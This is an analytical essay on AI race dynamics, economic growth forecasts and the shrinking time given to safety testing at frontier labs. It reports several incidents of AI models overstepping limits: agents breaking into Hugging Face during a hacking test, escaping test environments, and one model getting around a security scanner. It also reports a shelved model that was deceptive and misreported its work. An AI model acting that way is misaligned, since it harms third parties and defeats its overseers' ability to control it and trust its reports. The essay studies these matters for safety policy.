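Some economists accept that AI is progressing rapidly but doubt that economic growth will keep pace. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15%, but they note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario.

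Erdil's figures help explain why growth might stay so low. Labor earns about 60% of American income, and remote jobs earn 46% of wages, so remote work accounts for about 28% of the economy. If AI did all of it for free, and everyone who lost a job found an equally productive one elsewhere, the economy would produce about 38% more. Spread over ten years, that would add only 3.3 percentage points a year to growth.

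This simple calculation leaves out new inventions, which people who expect explosive growth are counting on. AI scientists might design better robots, which could then do the other 72% of the work. But building those robots, and the factories and power plants they need, would take time even with perfect designs.

### Dates, speed and danger

A person can accept all of these arguments about the economy and still expect a dangerous model soon. Mowshowitz distinguishes three points in time: when AI gains a given ability, when it changes the physical world, and when people can no longer alter the outcome. Moll and Imas argue about the second. The objection about scarce data is mainly a reason to expect TED-AI later, and it doesn't change the expected date of a SAR.

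Lifland and colleagues think serious danger begins before TED-AI, when a company uses a misaligned SAR to build its successors. This could happen while the model is still mediocre at legal work and before any customer has used it. In that case, tests that a company finishes just before public release would come too late, even if the rest of the world adopts the model slowly.

Models have already caused trouble from inside a developer, though it was far less serious than what the scenarios describe. In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. According to *The Verge*, as relayed by AI Forecast Ledger, Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live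 internet. These incidents reached the outside world without anyone outside Anthropic having to adopt the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay disputed the danger as well as the timeline. They argued that people could keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies, and that controlling AI would become a growing part of most jobs. By September 2026, Narayanan had made clear that this depends on people being able to check the overall process at enough points, though they don't have to supervise every task. He thinks control could break down if AI systems built their own successors in a closed loop, and he would rather regulate such loops than limit computing power.

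OpenAI agrees that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. This means testers can examine more than the model. They can also check whether the company's researchers still understand their agents' work and could stop it. A model might pass every test of its behavior while working in a research process that nobody can follow any longer.

Slow adoption can even add to the danger, because defenses have to spread too. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reported that American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies were responding to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity whose full significance was still unclear. An attacker with a new way to break codes can use it immediately,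 but the defense protects only organizations that have replaced their software. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

Slower growth in capabilities would help testers more directly than slow adoption. If ronbodkin's estimate is right, hard-to-check judgment could delay TED-AI by 20 months. But a developer wouldn't have to use that time to test each model for longer, and could instead train and deploy several more.

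## How competition reduces the time spent on safety

Whether a developer spends its spare months on testing depends partly on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this. In the model, a front-runner gives up some of its lead to make its system safer, so a developer whose rivals are close behind can do very little safety work without being overtaken.

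### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because they never get to run their AI.

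A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have high enmity even if its staff were friends with the winners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by D. If the front-runner chooses safety s, its rival can win only by choosing a level below s − D. The rival can therefore expect one of two payoffs:

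- **If it cuts corners and wins:** just under s − D
- **If it lets the front-runner win:** (1 − e)s

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The front-runner wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
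|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, the rival would have to drop its safety to just under 0.2 to win, for a payoff of about 0.2. Conceding gives it half of the front-runner's safety level of 0.4, which is also 0.2. If the front-runner raised its safety to 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get by conceding. The front-runner therefore lowers its safety to keep the rival from competing, even though the rival never overtakes it.

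### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
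| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When every team knows everyone's capability, the danger grows because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak may cut corners to have any chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close may each cut safety further to get ahead. But knowing everyone's capability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

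These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for AI companies. The model is more useful for showing that a race becomes safer with a longer lead, fewer competitors and less at stake in coming second.

### The lead in months

Suppose complete safety work on a new model would delay it by ten months, and the front-runner is four months ahead, so D is 0.4. With enmity of 0.5, the front-runner spends eight months on safety and its rival spends four. With enmity of 1, the front-runner spends four months and its rival spends none. The higher enmity cuts safety work by four months for both, but the difference between them stays at four months because it depends only on the lead.

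So a developer with a four-month lead can spend at most four months on extra testing, beyond what its nearest rival does, without being overtaken. It can stretch this time if it keeps improving its model slowly while it tests:

time until overtaken = lead / (1 − speed relative to the rival)

At half its rival's speed, a developer with a four-month lead stays in front for eight months.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. Estimates from August based on the Epoch Capabilities Index put Chinese developers about four to seven months behind. Four months is probably too low, because it implies that a Chinese model should have matched Claude Mythos Preview by August, and none seemed to.

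| Nearest rival | Lead | Extra testing if the leader stops | Extra testing at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company | 0–2 months | 0–2 months | 0–4 months |
| A Chinese company | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |

If one American company stopped development completely on its own, its American rivals would catch up within two months. The American companies could use their longer lead over China only by slowing down together. The lead also has to cover the testing of every later model. A company that is two months ahead and tests each new model for a month longer than its rivals would use up its lead after two models.

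These estimates mostly compare released models, and a company may have a larger lead with models it hasn't released. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. A rival may also need longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. If AI has made the leader's research twice as fast as the rival's, the rival would need eight months to match four months of the leader's progress. But a rival that stole the leader's model weights could catch up almost immediately.

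### Luck, safer technology and regulation

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65% chance of winning. If m is 50, it gives more than 99%. As m grows without limit, the front-runner's safety approaches D/e again. In a less decisive race, reducing safety improves a team's chances only slightly, so teams usually take more care. Making everyone's capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, except when the race is highly decisive, when it is riskier.

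Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, the pressure to cut corners on safety will grow as it becomes clearer how to automate research.

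Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but can't prevent an accident caused by the other. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, since several companies already run powerful models and any of them could make a serious mistake.

Better safety technology doesn't always reduce the danger. Suppose a developer can deploy a modest model with a 5% chance of disaster or a stronger one with a 30% chance, and chooses the modest one. Safety research then halves the stronger model's risk to 15%, which is low enough that the developer deploys it instead, tripling the chance of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that greater risk-taking can offset safety gains in this way when competitors are not yet deploying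 their riskiest technology. If they would deploy it anyway, making it safer reduces the danger.

They also find that a longer lead can be more dangerous. A rival that is far behind may give up, and one that has caught up can take the time to be careful. But a hostile rival that is behind and can still win may gamble on technology it doesn't understand. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a longer lead always lets the front-runner be at least as safe.

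Regulation has mixed effects in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In this model, a developer that ignores safety moves v times as fast but has a chance p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the race is short and the final prize is large, two thresholds matter:

- **Everyone does better if all are safe:** p > 1 − 1/v
- **Developers tend to choose safety on their own:** p > 1 − 1/(3v)

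If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but an unsafe developer can beat a safe one to the whole prize, and others copy it. Regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, developers are careful without it, and below 33%, it delays benefits that, in the model, outweigh the risk.

The 33% threshold is much too high for the disasters in the short-timeline scenarios. In the basic model, a developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has gained. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, society would be better off with safe development even if the risk were far below 33%.

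Hardly anyone has tested such models on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves increased the chance of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but the higher risk made no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

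In a further analysis that the researchers hadn't planned, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is modest evidence about how executives would behave. But it suggests that a company might cut corners because its rival has, even if the danger is obvious.

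### Does the winner take all?

Competition puts much less pressure on safety if coming second is nearly as good as winning. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models of competition mostly assume a single winner, although several advanced AI products could coexist. Four American companies currently sell broadly similar AI models. An essay in Lawfare adds that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances.

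Enmity is low if the winner takes only a little more than everyone else. With an enmity of 0.1, a lead of just 0.1 is enough for total safety. But copying also shortens leads, and in a race without a finish line, no developer can win and then take its time. Competition might then put less pressure on any one decision but continue indefinitely.

If recursive self-improvement began to accelerate AI research, a two-month lead might become permanent, and an executive might see second place as almost as bad as disaster. The third claim is therefore more plausible if the second is true in its stronger form. It could also be true if executives merely expected an intelligence explosion, since they would still race to get there first.

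### Customers, courts and the press

Developers also have reasons to be safe that the basic model leaves out. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses how customers, liability law and regulation can reward safety, but argues that competition could still make AI companies invest too little in it.

Customers mainly punish faults they notice. If an agent deletes a client's files, its maker may lose the contract. But nobody outside the company has reason to complain about a model that works well for customers while quietly sabotaging the company's internal research. Liability is also limited, because a court can't take more than a company owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore no greater for a disaster that kills millions than for one that bankrupts the company.

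Bad publicity could make safety more profitable. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates populations of developers and users in which the media report unsafe products. Coverage can lead developers to choose safety, but not if the reports are unreliable or safety is too expensive. Reporters have little reliable information about models that companies use only internally, and in the scenarios the greatest danger comes from that internal use. These incentives are therefore a good reason to expect companies to test their products, but a weaker one to expect them to delay internal use.

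### Whether talk of a race creates one

Enmity depends partly on what people believe a rival would do if it won, so rhetoric can increase it. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the front-runner's safety without any change in technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to promote the idea that America must beat China. The article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who calls the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

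*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that many advocates of racing dismiss diplomacy by arguing that China would race whatever the United States did. It also notes that a race can leave both countries worse off. If each government races only because it expects the other to, both expectations will come true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the belief that someone else is racing, or soon will be, as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing.

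Governments have raced before against rivals they wrongly believed were ahead. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how secrecy can make a race worse when one side is in fact far behind.

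There are signs that China's AI effort has been similarly exaggerated. *AI 2027*, for example, wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would lead a merger of the country's AI companies in 2026. An American company that cites an all-out Chinese effort to justify haste may be overestimating its rival. But competition from other American companies, which are at most two months behind, is reason enough to hurry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism therefore weakens the claim that governments must race more than the claim that companies will.

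### Prisoner's dilemma or stable restraint?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. It may instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. Mutual restraint would then depend on trust, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it depends on some way to punish or reward the players. In January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused, which fits an assurance game if they meant it.

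The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when each description applies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can race, pause or develop at any speed in between. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Racing raises a company's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the annual risk λ is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

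| Annual risk λ | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

If, for illustration, α is 30% a year, β is 20% and g is one-half, the thresholds are 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, the companies would earn more if both raced than if both held back, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else bears a risk that the companies leave out of their calculations. Between 5% and 15%, both companies would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

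The thresholds could be much higher for AI. In August, AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, down from about tenfold in earlier years. If racing alone raised profits sixfold a year, α would be about 180%. Raising β in proportion would put the thresholds at 30% and 90%. These are continuous rates, so a rate of 90% means a 59% chance of disaster within a year. Growth that fast can't last, and profits may not follow revenue, so these figures overstate the incentive to race, but they show why a company that fears disaster might still do so.

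Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's internal models, because one could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. In the slower example, with a risk of 5.5% a year and future profits discounted at 15%, restraint survives only if companies reveal their progress within about six months. At a risk of 10%, it survives a delay of more than five years. Secrecy therefore matters most when restraint is barely worthwhile. But if profits, risks and discounting all ran six times as fast, the six-month limit would shrink to one month, which is shorter than Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use.

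Fudenberg and Koh's finding seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information could make a race more dangerous. The results differ because of what teams can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies keep watching each other and can respond if one speeds up, which makes it riskier to break an understanding. This is closer to how AI companies behave, since they release models repeatedly and can change their plans. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies and assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do.

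In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can't start again, and each company is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust is low, rational companies race until disaster, even when both would stop if each were sure the other was rational. If trust is high, they are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, finding out sooner whether a rival has stopped can backfire, because both companies may wait for proof that the other has stopped, in which case neither does.

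Other models differ on whether a severe enough risk would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it might not, if being first is valuable enough. If a company thinks its rival will cause the same disaster anyway, the size of the disaster gives it no reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

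A developer with a clear lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the most dangerous model is its own. Slowing down alone does very little if three other companies are level with it, and the American companies are currently close to that position. They could still sustain restraint, but each would need good reason to believe that the others were also holding back.

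## How much time safety testing gets in practice

If the race models are right, a developer with rivals close behind will test for about as long as its lead allows. This is hard to check against the record because "testing" can mean anything from an automated exam that finishes overnight to a laboratory study that takes months.

### The steps of a testing program

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous models, sets out a fairly typical program. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model above the High threshold for weapons or cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release, and one above a Critical threshold needs them during development.

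Tests of dangerous capabilities come first. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from it. A score above a preset level suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", in which experts probe the model by hand or run experiments in a biology laboratory.

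One test often creates the need for another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to take control of both.

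Alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. OpenAI gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the tests. Testers also use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

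Outside evaluators may repeat or extend some of this work, but OpenAI promises in the framework to involve them in deeper capability tests only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy the model. Top executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### What automation can speed up

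With enough chips, a company can run and score thousands of short tests in a day. AI can also write new test scenarios, search for jailbreaks and read records of what an agent did.

Other work takes a fixed amount of time. If a task keeps an agent busy for two weeks, testing the agent on it takes two weeks, and running a thousand copies at once produces more results, but not sooner. Laboratory biology experiments are similarly limited by the speed of cellular processes. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects problems that short tests rarely reveal to become more common as models improve, because of long tasks, memory and large groups of agents.

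Fixing faults also takes time. Suppose each attempt takes a week of training and three days of testing, and the third attempt works. The process takes 30 days, and would still take about 21 if automation cut the testing to almost nothing. A developer that waits for the finished model before it starts testing therefore has little time for repairs unless it postpones the release.

### From six months to a few days

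The best-known evidence that safety testing is getting shorter is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the newspaper found that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, so the tests may have become narrower as well as shorter.

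OpenAI published its revised framework within days of the report. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. This is a partial defense of shorter testing, since GPT-4 was a new model and a small update to a model that testers already know should need less work. The newspaper also compared one long case with the shortest recent ones. But OpenAI relies on deep dives to confirm that its automated tests measure the right things, and these are the hardest part of testing to fit into a week.

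Some companies were also publishing safety reports late or not at all. That spring, *TechCrunch* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a late report means that the tests were late too.

Outside evaluators have often been brought in near the end of a model's development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then, the company might have been using the model internally for weeks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also found that evaluators had mostly done their testing from outside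 the company, where they couldn't examine how it monitored its own agents.

There is no consistent public record of how many days these evaluators had with each model, so nobody can say whether the typical period has grown or shrunk. But the form of their access is changing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that four organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, would assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside. METR had already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but it was measuring the pace of research there, and no model's release depended on the result.

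### Models in use before their safeguards are ready

A company can start using a model internally long before it has found the model's main faults. OpenAI reports that a new model built to work for long periods got around a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable. Employees were in effect testing the model by working with it. After this and similar incidents, the company paused internal deployment, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the incidents into new tests.

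Tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. The company had focused on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

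OpenAI then extended the monitoring, using about 20% as much computing power as it takes to run the monitored models. For Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. This evaluation happens before the model can help build its successor, unlike a test just before release.

California considers these efforts inadequate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

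### OpenAI slows down

The same months provide the best evidence against the claim that developers won't stop to test. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources toward safety.

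OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. A limited set of organizations got access first (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | Reason | Time involved |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Release came 27 days after the warning |
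| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | September 20 to October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a company releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and two related models, Sol and Luna, followed later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was billed as a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

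On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

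In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's executives see worrying but inconclusive results and decide that they don't justify losing two months. By contrast, OpenAI's executives gave up a release over worrying results, without demanding proof that the model would cause a disaster. Their decision counts against the assumption that a company will ignore anything short of proof.

OpenAI gave up much less than the fictional OpenBrain would have, though. It already had a strong Astra model on sale, and its customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of November, at most about seven weeks later than planned. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Those reasons would be weaker for a fault that customers never noticed. OpenAI's announcement was also about release, whereas OpenBrain would have had to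 stop using its best model for research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, but says that doing so gives the company more confidence to proceed. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares, so it has reasons to advertise its caution, but canceling the October release and halting the training runs were real sacrifices.

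In the summer of 2025, Samaa TV reported that OpenAI had postponed an openly downloadable model for a second time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back once people had them. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

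### Precautions that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements for a type of danger if it confirms that another developer has released a model posing that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

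The clause applies to safeguards and affects testing only indirectly, since weaker safeguards take less time to build and check. It can't start a decline in standards, because OpenAI has to stay more careful than the rival. But a decline could spread if every developer had the same clause, since a single careless company could lead the rest to lower their standards to just above its own.

The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that one, and OpenAI's refusals prevent little. A misaligned model, however, can cause harm without a malicious user. If two companies each run a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%, almost twice the risk from one model. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor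 reason to relax precautions against misalignment.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause for Astra. Its statements in August and September describe stricter requirements, even though its closest rival wasn't slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

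When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Its stated willingness to slow down depends on its rivals verifiably doing the same.

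OpenAI's clause covers the conditions under which it may become less careful, whereas Anthropic has described when it would become more careful. Anthropic's position is easier to defend if a pause by one company would give the lead to a less cautious one. But if every company waits for the others, none of them will pause. METR had agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models automating research was low, so Anthropic's refusal to slow down in August doesn't prove that it was reckless.

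### Whether companies keep their commitments

Published commitments are hard to enforce when the company that wrote them also decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. By September 1, it had decided that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. Whether the partial stop satisfied the framework depends on whether the stricter controls already met the Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

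The framework also sets few requirements for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High category for self-improvement, which under the 2025 rules requires better security but no additional alignment tests. The Critical category begins when a model is a superhuman AI researcher, or when OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A model could double the company's pace without reaching the Critical category. GPT-6.2 Astra faces stricter rules anyway because it is Critical for hacking.

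When the *Financial Times* published its report, neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules on safety testing. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In response, OpenAI published a document in May 2026 on how its practices fit California and European Union law, and said that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the world. The California law doesn't set a minimum testing time, so a company can test for only a few days and still comply.

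*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests a stricter rule under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term goal. Requiring documentation during training would move much of the safety work to before a model is finished, when there is still time to fix problems.

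### Less time, or too little for what models can do

If the *Financial Times*'s figures are right, testing time at OpenAI fell sharply between 2023 and 2025, but it doesn't seem to have kept falling for the most capable models. OpenAI had already run tests on Astra when it issued its warning, and it spent nearly four more weeks on tests and safeguards before the release. That is much longer than a few days but much shorter than the six months GPT-4 received.

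Testing has almost certainly not kept up with what models can do. GPT-4 could complete tasks that took people about three and a half minutes, while Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without help. More automation lets testers do more in a month than they could in 2023, but there are also more ways in which a model could cause serious harm. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found in October 2026 that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially now that some risks arise during development.

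Competition probably explains some of the earlier decline, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The *Financial Times* report described a company racing its rivals. Yet even a company with no rivals would spend less time on each model if it had better automated tests and released smaller updates more often. To separate these causes, researchers would need the start and end dates of the tests, so they could check whether companies cut them short when a competitor is about to release something.

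Nearly all the dated evidence also comes from OpenAI, where insiders talked to reporters in 2025 and the company announced its own pauses in 2026. This evidence reveals little about Google, SpaceX or the Chinese developers.

OpenAI's delays in 2026 rule out the simplest version of the third claim, that competition prevents any delay. They don't contradict the race models, because each known delay was shorter than the two months that may separate the leading American companies. The delays may have been short because competition kept OpenAI from waiting longer, or because the problems took only weeks to fix. A problem that took six months to fix would be a much harder test of OpenAI's willingness to wait.

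## What safety tests can miss in capable agents

A month of testing reveals less about a strong model than about a weak one. Strong models get top scores on tests that once distinguished between models, and they take on tasks that can last for weeks. They may also recognize when they are being tested, and some of their faults appear only when many agents run at the same time. Most of these problems occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill.

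### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. On July 7 and 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

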